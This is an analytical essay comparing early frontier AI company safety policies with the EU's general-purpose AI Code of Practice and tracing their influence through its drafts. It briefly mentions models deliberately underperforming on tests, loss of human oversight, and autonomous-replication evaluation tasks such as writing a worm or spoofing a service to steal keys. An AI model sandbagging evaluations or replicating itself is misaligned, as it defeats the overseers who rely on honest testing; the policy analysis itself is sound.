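| Threshold scheme | AI Safety Levels, each covering the model as a whole | Four grades, from low to critical, for each risk | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" |
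| Risks covered | Misuse, mainly for weapons and cyberattacks; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| One threshold | ASL-3: the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | "High" for weapons: the model helps someone with basic training make one, or an expert develop a new kind of threat | The model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
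| Testing interval | Every 4x increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Every 6x increase in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" | Put release or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |
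| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy; a designated officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | Not specified |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information they give is either too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides.

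A model could reach ASL-3 by making catastrophic misuse much more likely or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. For the second, Anthropic published a draft test with five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One task was to write a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and another was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, because Anthropic thought a developer could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model that passed half the tasks reached the threshold. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders, but they were specific enough for outsiders to criticize.

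Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, its security would be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. It would release the model only if leading experts had tried for dozens of hours to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If a test triggered a warning before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If it found that a model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, it would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which responds to the UK government's interest in such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

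Anthropic could loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency after consulting governments, for instance if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency, and Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, to avoid a race to the bottom.

In the policy, Anthropic thanked METR for its advice and said it had written the commitments in the spirit of the framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. It also credited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. This complicates the claim that company frameworks were a source of the EU's rules, because the first of them already drew in part on what governments, including the EU, were proposing.

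#### OpenAI

OpenAI scored each model twice. The first score came from testing the model without safeguards, including versions that staff had fine-tuned for misuse, and determined how well OpenAI had to guard the weights. The second score came after OpenAI added safeguards and determined whether the company could release the model. OpenAI could therefore release a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards brought its score down to "medium".

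In an example OpenAI gave, a new model scores "high" on persuasion, meaning it could sway people as effectively as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. A specialist Preparedness team reports the result to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The leadership could also decide without the group, which had no veto.

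For models with "critical" abilities, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start a task at that level of risk unless someone explicitly told it to. The framework was also meant to make arguments about catastrophe more scientific. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). But the science was at an early stage, and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative.

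#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe damage in a given field, then asked what minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It was the only one of the three to treat automated AI research as a separate field of risk. A model would reach the lower of the two thresholds in this field if it could greatly speed up AI research at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

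Its testing schedule left less room for error than Anthropic's. It aimed to test every time effective compute grew sixfold, using tests meant to give a warning before a model came within a factor of six of the threshold. A model that only just failed to trigger the warning could therefore reach the threshold by the next test, whereas Anthropic's figures left a margin between the next test and the threshold.

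The framework was also unfinished in a more basic way, because Google DeepMind had not yet decided which protections each threshold required. It had described five levels of security, numbered from 0 to 4, and four levels of safeguards for released models, but had not matched them to the thresholds. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as exploratory, said that models at the time did not pose these risks, and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. They also said that the response to a test result should weigh benefits against risks, which gave the company more discretion. The framework left for a later version the risk of misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people's interests without anyone misusing them.

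A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework cites METR's proposal, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a UK government paper on frontier AI safety. OpenAI had also acknowledged responsible scaling policies in its own document. These references meet the third test of descent, so there is good evidence that the three companies' policies are related to each other and to work by METR and at least one government.

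### From three companies to sixteen

Four days after Google DeepMind announced its framework, the UK and South Korea opened a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (including Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

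Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure the risks of its most capable models, the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If safeguards could not do this, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also committed to accountable governance and public transparency.

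METR and the three early adopters had built their policies around what a model can do. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed instead to say how much risk would be intolerable. Capability and risk are related, but a very capable model may pose little risk if its safeguards work. The companies also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.

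All seven Code signatories named in the opening section had already promised at Seoul to write a safety framework, as had Meta, which did not sign the Code. The Code's drafters were therefore requiring a document that most of the relevant companies had already agreed to produce.

METR then began to compare the published policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes matching passages from different companies side by side, with page numbers. An early edition used Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's beta framework, and METR later updated the comparison with the version of its policy that Anthropic published in October 2024. The comparison would be convenient for anyone drafting rules, since it shows what companies already had in common. When METR wrote its own model document for developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), it drew mainly on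 the Code and secondarily on *Common Elements*.

The three original policies agree on a good deal, though less than their shared ancestry might suggest:

| Element | Policies that had it, out of three |
|---|---|
| Thresholds based on what a model can do | 3 |
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy among the risks | 3 |
| Testing intervals based on effective compute | 3 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 3 |
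| A possible halt to development as well as release | 3 |
| Specific safeguards or limits for a given threshold | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| A threshold for automated AI research | 2 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| A commitment to independent audits | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Persuasion as a risk | 1 (OpenAI) |

Anthropic also mentioned automated AI research and external audits, but only in its early ideas for ASL-4. OpenAI promised audits at intervals that its own advisory group, leadership or board would set.

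### Early criticisms and replies

Many critics thought that the companies had set their thresholds too high. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, singled out the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which a model could reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in all software, without human help. A model could do a lot of damage long before that. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, also thought that the "critical" thresholds seemed too high, along with the "high" threshold for autonomy, and warned that a mistake here could be fatal. OpenAI had already described the thresholds as speculative in the framework and promised to refine them. This addresses concerns about particular thresholds better than the objection that a company with a product to sell chooses them.

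The policies were also vague. Zvi was glad that OpenAI had published a framework at all and said it exceeded his expectations, but he found parts of it "very vague" and thought it depended on the company honouring its spirit. For example, one result in the framework's sample scorecard is that security professionals find less than "X%" more bugs with the help of a GPT model, and OpenAI had not filled in the X. It labelled the scorecard as purely illustrative, so the omission was not deceptive, but nobody could hold the company to a limit without a number. Another forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, criticised Google DeepMind's policy. Its commitment to halt was weaker than Anthropic's because the company could write more precise tests instead of stopping.

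The best defence of the policies' vagueness was that more precise rules would have been wrong. Anthropic compared its position to building an aeroplane while flying it. METR expected the first policies to be rough, and hoped that outsiders would compare and criticise them until they improved. This is reasonable for a first version, but it meant that the policies' value depended on companies making them stricter over time, when they were equally free to relax them.

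Other critics worried that people would treat the voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. They were reacting to ARC Evals' original announcement, still preserved in *ARC Evals*, which called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A month later METR revised the text to say that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient, and that METR does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post defending the policies, argued that the pause campaigners' demands lacked a coherent policy, whereas tying further scaling to test results was concrete and a necessary first step.

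Some objections came from people who knew about managing risk in other industries. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists a post called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". So in 2023 people were already arguing publicly over whether AI developers should have their own method or use general risk management, the rival source described in the opening section.

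The most serious weakness was the lack of outside enforcement. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". METR acknowledged that careful companies might slow down while careless ones continued at full speed. It suggested that in some such cases, a company that had exhausted other options could keep scaling if it openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Such disclosure would not itself reduce the danger.

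Several of the policies' supporters agreed with the critics on this point. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who later helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's press release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### What would identify these policies in a later text

If the drafters of the Code borrowed from these policies, some features are much better evidence than others. A written policy, a responsible officer and outside audits prove little, because the DSA already required very large platforms to have a compliance function and annual audits. The following features are harder to find in platform law, product-safety law or a general risk-management standard:

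- The company defines levels of danger by what a model can do, and defines at least one level that its models have not yet reached.
- It tests again as effective compute grows, and leaves a margin in case a model improves faster than expected between tests.
- It tries to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards, because a thief or a determined user might do the same.
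- It protects the weights from theft even if it never releases the model.
- It can halt the development of a model, as well as its release, until the right safeguards are ready.

The margin is weaker evidence than it may look because engineers in many fields allow for error. It would be stronger evidence when combined with the other features, or if the Code tied it to the same uncertainties about testing.

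The White House commitments of July 2023 covered most of the risks on the Code's list before any of the three companies had published its policy, so the Code need not have taken them from the companies. Only OpenAI's policy covered persuasion, which is close to harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. But the DSA requires platforms to consider effects on elections and civic discourse, so the manipulation risk could have come from either OpenAI's policy or the DSA.

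## The drafting record of the Code and a study comparing it with company practice

The Code's drafters cited the Seoul commitments in their early provisions on frameworks, testing and release decisions, and suggested testing intervals that match those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The best evidence that company policies shaped the Code would be a citation of one, but the drafters named none in these provisions. The corresponding final provisions contain neither the Seoul citation nor those intervals, so the link to company practice is easier to see in the drafts.

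### Who wrote the safety chapter

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, three of which produced the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Their six vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

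A drafter could have no financial interest in the companies and still know their ideas well. Anderljung, for example, had already been first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how to regulate these models that he wrote with company staff.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the consultation's opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a closing message reproduced by CEPIC, a picture industry association, the organisers counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 feedback responses. Civil society groups, academics and companies could all attend the working groups and comment in writing.

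Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each of the four drafting rounds. The European Commission justified this by pointing out that the Code is mainly addressed to them. The workshops let companies explain their existing policies directly to the drafters, and later became part of a dispute over access.

### What the chairs said they drew on

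The chairs gave their fullest list of sources at the end of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 14 November 2024. They named a review of "existing best practices", the public consultation, a workshop with companies, and several international documents, including the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. They called the AI Act the most important source.

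In the same draft's opening statement, the chairs also mentioned EU codes of practice and gave the Code of Practice on Disinformation as an example. That code deals with online platforms, so the chairs were looking at platform regulation as well as AI policy.

The chairs' stated sources changed slightly after that. In December 2024 they added "industry best practice" and the companies' own expertise and experience. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, kept both additions but no longer mentioned the disinformation code. The additions matter more than the one dropped example, because with them the chairs openly acknowledged company practice as an influence.

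The chairs and vice-chairs' statement, published with the final text and reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is less helpful on this point. They credit feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but most of the statement is advice to the Commission. They warn that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years unless the Commission acts. They also want regular updates to the chapter, perhaps every two years, and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

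### Traces of company policies in the drafts

The "Safety and Security Framework" appears in the first draft, as Measure 7. Each signatory would have to write down the policies it follows to assess and reduce systemic risks. The name is close to Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework", but the idea could also have come from recital 114 of the AI Act, which the drafters quoted in a footnote. The recital gives "risk-management policies" as an example of how companies should handle systemic risk, so a drafter who had never seen a company safety framework could have written Measure 7 based on the recital.

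The testing schedule is harder to explain that way. The drafters wanted companies to collect evidence at regular points during training, and suggested "every four-fold increase in effective compute" as an example. Anthropic's first policy used the same interval and unit. In December the drafters changed the example to every two- to fourfold increase, a range that also includes the twofold interval in OpenAI's first framework. The final text has no figure and lets a company define its testing points by time, training compute, stage of development or other factors.

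Effective compute is a specialised measure, and safety policies used it to schedule tests before the Code did. I know of no reason why a drafter working only from EU law or a general risk-management standard would choose it. The match could still come from a shared source, such as METR's work, and the use of the number four could be a coincidence because it is a round number.

The drafters also proposed "if-then" requirements like those in the companies' policies. They wanted each company to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers, including at least one where the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". This is very close to what companies had promised at Seoul. In the second draft, they replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", a more common term in risk management, which made the resemblance less obvious.

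One provision has a documented route back to Seoul:

1. In the first draft, companies would have to say when outsiders, including governments, would have input into decisions about developing or releasing a model, or would have to authorise them.
2. After feedback, the drafters made clear in the second draft that companies did not have to involve outsiders, only to be open about whether they did. They cited a specific clause of the Seoul commitments, Outcome 3.VIII, as the standard to match.
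3. In the final text, Measure 1.1 asks each company to describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders such as governments influences these decisions. It does not mention Seoul.

This meets the third test of descent for one small part of the Code. But the source is an agreement between governments and companies, so it supports a weaker version of the claim, that company practice reached the Code partly through a text governments helped to shape.

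The second draft also made company policies a standard for judging other companies. Signatories would have to take other companies' published frameworks "or similar policies" into account when updating their own. One proposed indicator of success was that a framework should be as rigorous, broad and deep as those of other companies with similar risks. The drafters expected signatories to read each other's policies, and had presumably read them too.

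The safety margin is further evidence, because the drafters tied it to the particular weaknesses of testing AI models. In the second draft, the margin had to allow for testers failing to bring out a model's full abilities and for the model improving after release. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a buffer for similar reasons.

#### Sources that were not company policies

The second draft also clearly drew on other sources. The drafters took their security target from RAND, an American research organisation that had defined security levels for protecting model weights. For larger companies, they recommended a chief risk officer and the "Three Lines" model, a general scheme that separates the people who run a business from those who oversee its risks and those who audit it. They also cited several cybersecurity standards.

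The chairs wrote in a note on the provisions for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks that their primary goal in this draft had been to align them with existing risk-management standards. This is direct evidence from the drafters that those standards, one of the rival sources, shaped the Code. These three steps are central to the Code's risk assessment, and they owe more to the standards than to any AI company.

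The Code's drafters wanted a term for a company's leadership that would work for different kinds of organisation. They chose "management body", citing Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) as an example of established usage. Article 41 contains the rules on compliance officers that the AI Act's negotiators had left out. The borrowing is small, but it shows that the DSA was a source for the Code as well as the AI Act.

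### How the list of risks changed

The list of compulsory risks became shorter over the first three drafts, while the number of provisions rose and then fell.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety provisions | 17 measures | 19 commitments | 16 commitments | 10 commitments |
| Compulsory risks | 6 | 5 | 4, judging by METR's sample framework | 4 |
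| Performance indicators | Planned | Provisional examples | Dropped | None |

The six risks in the first draft were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, in December, the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They also narrowed the manipulation risk to focus on large-scale manipulation by highly capable models. The first draft had included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge".

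The drafters then removed discrimination from the compulsory risks. METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the third draft, has sections on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but none on discrimination. The same four risks are compulsory in the final Code.

The chairs had explained in December how they chose risks. A risk had to fit the Act's definition, and they also considered how fast and how irreversible the harm might be, whether international documents recognised the risk, and whether the company behind a model could assess it. Their last criterion was whether existing work by companies, scientists or others had shown that parts of the risk could be assessed. This favours risks that companies already test for, so it gave company practice some influence over the list, although discrimination had passed the same criteria in December and was removed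 only later.

### How sixteen commitments became ten

Most of the drop from sixteen commitments to ten came from reorganisation. Nine commitments in the third draft have a direct successor in the final text. They cover the framework, risk identification, risk analysis, risk acceptance, safety safeguards, security, the Model Report, responsibility within the company, and serious incidents. The drafters combined documentation and public transparency into the tenth commitment.

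The drafters moved the other five commitments into the rest of the chapter. They made assessment throughout a model's life and regular review of the framework part of the first commitment. They put the promise not to retaliate against staff who report risks into a measure on healthy risk culture, and divided the duty to notify the AI Office between the provisions on the framework and those on the Model Report. Independent outside assessment no longer has its own commitment, but the drafters kept requirements for it in the detailed rules on evaluating models.

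The performance indicators were a bigger loss. Some in the second draft set numerical targets. For the most serious risks, a company would aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on bringing out a model's abilities as it spent on its largest non-safety project. Larger companies would also devote 10% of research hours to exploratory safety work. None of the three original company policies had targets like these, and by March the chairs had told participants not to expect any in the final Code.

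### What a comparison with company documents found

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards. It covers more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure under the draft's sixteen safety commitments, it collects relevant passages from these documents.

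For most of the Code's measures, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies. Much of what the drafters wanted was therefore already familiar to the industry, which suggests that regulators did not invent the Code from scratch.

The study does not present its results as a test of legal compliance, and it takes no position on the merits of the Code or the company policies. A relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires. For example, a company that mentions outside testing in a model card has not promised to have every new model tested. Public documents also show only what a company has chosen to publish about its practice.

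The fact that companies already followed a practice also does not prove that the drafters took it from them. The Code would include incident reporting even if no company had ever done it, because Article 55 of the Act requires it. The same is true of telling the Commission about a model that meets the threshold, which Article 52 requires.

The Cohere and xAI policies also came too late to be the origin of Measure 7. The Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, in February 2025, fell between the Code's second and third drafts. A March 2025 list by METR includes policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Cohere, G42, xAI and others. Cohere's is dated February 2025, and xAI's is a draft dated 20 February. The first draft of the Code had been public for three months by then, so both companies could have read it before publishing their policies. The three original policies and METR's 2023 proposal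 are much better candidates for the origin of the measure.

A later comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), has this problem more severely. It and its companion tables, *Indicator Risk Treatment* and *Indicator Risk Governance*, compare the final Code with company policies. Three of the five policies they use, from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are versions dated after the Commission published the Code, so any likeness could have come from companies adjusting to the EU. The tables also have columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai but list no policy for them, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, had promised at Seoul to write one. "Industry practice" in these comparisons therefore mostly means that of American companies.

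*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer, which would be surprising if it only recorded them. But the Code could both draw on existing practices and improve them, because the drafters could take a familiar measure and make it stricter, more detailed or harder to abandon.

### The complaint that companies had too much influence

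In April 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported on an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, named for the access that model developers had to the drafting process, makes the case at length.

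Two more accusations followed in June. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported on a planned complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

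The European Commission defended the workshops by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to companies that provide these models. It also promised, in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), to share the minutes with all participants. This is a reasonable response to criticism of the workshops, but it does not address the accusation about late access, because minutes of a workshop cannot show what happened outside it.

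Participants' resources mattered as well as their formal access. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it fast and technically demanding. A large company can assign specialists to read each draft within weeks, but a small charity usually cannot.

Feedback changed the text, sometimes in ways that suited companies. The first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and could lead legal departments to restrict internal research on systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement. They did not name the respondents, so readers cannot tell from the text whether companies prompted the change.

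Lobbying the drafters is different from having them borrow from a company's safety framework, but participants in the dispute tend to confuse the two. Through lobbying, a company persuades the drafters to remove or soften a measure. Its safety framework can influence the Code even if the company doesn't want it to, because the drafters may turn a voluntary promise into something a regulator can check. Evidence of heavy lobbying therefore does little to show that the Code's content came from company policies.

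### The complaint that the drafts went beyond the Act

Companies and their allies complained of the opposite problem. In a confidential lobby paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules, and said that members of civil society led the working groups. Kroet reported that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

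The complaint had some merit when applied to the second draft. Article 55 does not specify how a company should divide its engineers' time. The AI Office noted in that draft that part of the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the Act's definition has to mean the same thing for companies that sign the Code and companies that do not.

The chairs replied mainly by changing the text. They dropped the performance indicators, and in the third draft they promised that measures would be proportionate to the risks and not excessively burdensome. They also insisted throughout that the Act was their main guide, and in the second draft they tied each safety commitment to the legal duty it was meant to fulfil.

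Outside assessment was harder to settle. Article 55 does not require it, but the drafters kept it in every version. After the first draft, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted them to be entirely voluntary. Under the drafters' compromise, a company that signs the Code must use outside assessors before release unless it can show, broadly, that the model is safe enough without them. This goes beyond what the Act explicitly demands, but it can be defended as a way to meet the duty to assess risks properly. A company that disagrees can decline to sign and show compliance by other means.

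Meta's objection is also relevant to the two-source claim. By March 2025 the company had published its own safety framework, but it still opposed a Code built around such frameworks. It objected to the detail and the obligation, neither of which it would have faced under a policy it wrote itself and could change at will.

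## The Safety and Security Framework compared with company policies

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said that the EU Frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In his 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates company safety policies, went further: he listed the names companies use for their policies and treated "Safety and Security Framework" as one more name for the same document.

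Anthropic has an obvious interest in being the model for EU rules, and Campos was explaining the Code rather than tracing its history, so the texts of the policies and the Code are better evidence than their statements. In August 2024, a month before the Code's opening session, METR identified nine elements common to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All nine have a counterpart in the final Code. By March 2025, twelve companies had published policies, and METR counted how many contained each element.

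| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | Counterpart in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measure 4.1 |
| Safeguards for released models | 11 | Commitment 5 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Commitment 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | Measure 4.2 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | Measure 4.2 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Appendix 3.2 |
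| A schedule for testing | 9 | Measure 1.2 |
| Accountability | 10 | Commitment 8 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Measure 1.3 |

Some of these matches mean little, since almost any regulator would ask for accountability and regular updates. The more useful details are those where the drafters kept or changed an unusual feature of the company policies.

### What the framework contains

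Measure 1.1 asks for a high-level description of everything the company does to assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework also has to cover:

- the points at which the company will run extra tests, and why it chose them;
- its systemic risk tiers, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- its estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier;
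- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed;
- who is responsible for what, and how the company updates the framework.

The drafters kept the central idea of the company policies, which was to pair levels of ability with safeguards, and added two requirements. The company has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

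Companies wrote their policies for the public, so they left some information out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta withheld the details of how its threat scenarios could unfold, and Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related abilities only with selected organisations. Companies have less reason to hide such details from a regulator that must keep them confidential, but a "high-level description" may still omit them.

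### When the company tests, and when it reviews the framework

Under Measure 1.2, a company runs quick tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least once, before the model goes on the market. The quick tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards of scientific rigour. If their results are worrying, the company has to investigate further or start a full assessment.

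The original company policies scheduled tests mainly by effective compute, whereas the Code lets a company choose its own trigger points for tests as long as it justifies them. In a template for developers, METR scheduled a test at every doubling of effective compute, the interval in OpenAI's first policy. It also included tests after each later stage of training and before the model gets new tools. Scheduling tests by effective compute is therefore one way to follow Measure 1.2.

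For the full assessment, the Code has detailed rules on bringing out a model's abilities. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly on a test. The drafters considered 20 business days enough for most evaluations. Seven of the twelve company policies had some commitment to testing a model's full abilities, but such a commitment would be surprising in a general risk-management standard.

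Both the Code and Anthropic's policy allow a company to do less safety work on a model that differs little from an earlier one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic decided Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need its most comprehensive assessment because the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. The Code has a stricter version, the "similarly safe or safer model". Such a model must score no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The company can then skip some requirements, including the use of outside evaluators.

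All twelve policies mentioned updates, though often in little detail. Measure 1.3 requires a company to review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. In the review, the company must assess whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next year. It must also record every time it broke its own rules, explain why, and plan how to avoid doing so again. Anthropic had promised something similar, a third-party review of its procedural commitments about once a year.

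A signatory can still weaken its framework, but it has to explain the change in a changelog, send the new version to the AI Office and keep the framework at least state of the art.

### Tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 is the closest match between the Code and the company policies. For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define tiers by what its models can do, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Anthropic's first policy combined the same two features. ISO 31000, the DSA and product-safety law have nothing like this combination.

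The main change is that the tiers must be measurable. Most companies had described their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, was a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make them. The Future of Life Institute found that the policies Anthropic and OpenAI published in spring 2025 did not clearly link thresholds to particular test results. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defended descriptions in words, saying they left room for judgement while methods of assessing these risks were still immature.

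xAI did use numbers. Its August 2025 policy says that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. However, these numbers measure how a model behaves, and a model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. Under the Code, a company can take behaviour into account, but it has to define its tiers by capabilities first.

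The Code also requires a company to justify its tiers by showing how they keep each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it set its thresholds. Some critics object that companies still choose the tiers themselves.

When a company compares a model with its tiers, the Code requires it to leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards fail. Anthropic's 2023 margin mainly allowed for improvement between tests. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't set its size.

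### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company tests how well its models can help someone make a biological weapon. Its tier for this risk begins at a score of 50%, and under its framework a model in the tier is unacceptable without extra safeguards. The company thinks its tests could understate a model's ability by up to 10 points, so it adds 10 points to every score before comparing it with the tier.

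A model that scores 38% is treated as scoring 48% and passes. A model that scores 45% is treated as scoring 55% and fails, although its actual score is below the tier.

For the model that scored 45%, Measure 4.2 requires the company to do three things before it proceeds:

1. It keeps the model off the market, or restricts, withdraws or recalls it, as necessary.
2. It adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology, or better protection for the weights.
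3. It identifies and analyses the risks again, and makes a new decision about whether they are acceptable.

The safeguards would not change the 45% score if the company measures the model's ability without them. The new decision depends on how well the safeguards work. Testers try to get past the filter, and the company leaves a margin for attackers who do better than the testers. If the remaining risk meets the criteria in its framework, the company can release the model while still treating it as in the tier. Otherwise it has to repeat the process or give up on the release.

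The company could also improve its measurements. If more thorough testing finds a score of 46% and the company can justify a margin of 3 points instead of 10, the model counts as 49% and passes. The change could be a real improvement in the science or a convenient way to get a model released, and the AI Office would have to judge which.

Measure 4.2 also applies if a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so it may cover the model that scored 38% too. If the next stage of training is likely to add 5 points, the model will count as 53%, and the company has to act before starting that stage.

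### How the decision to proceed changed

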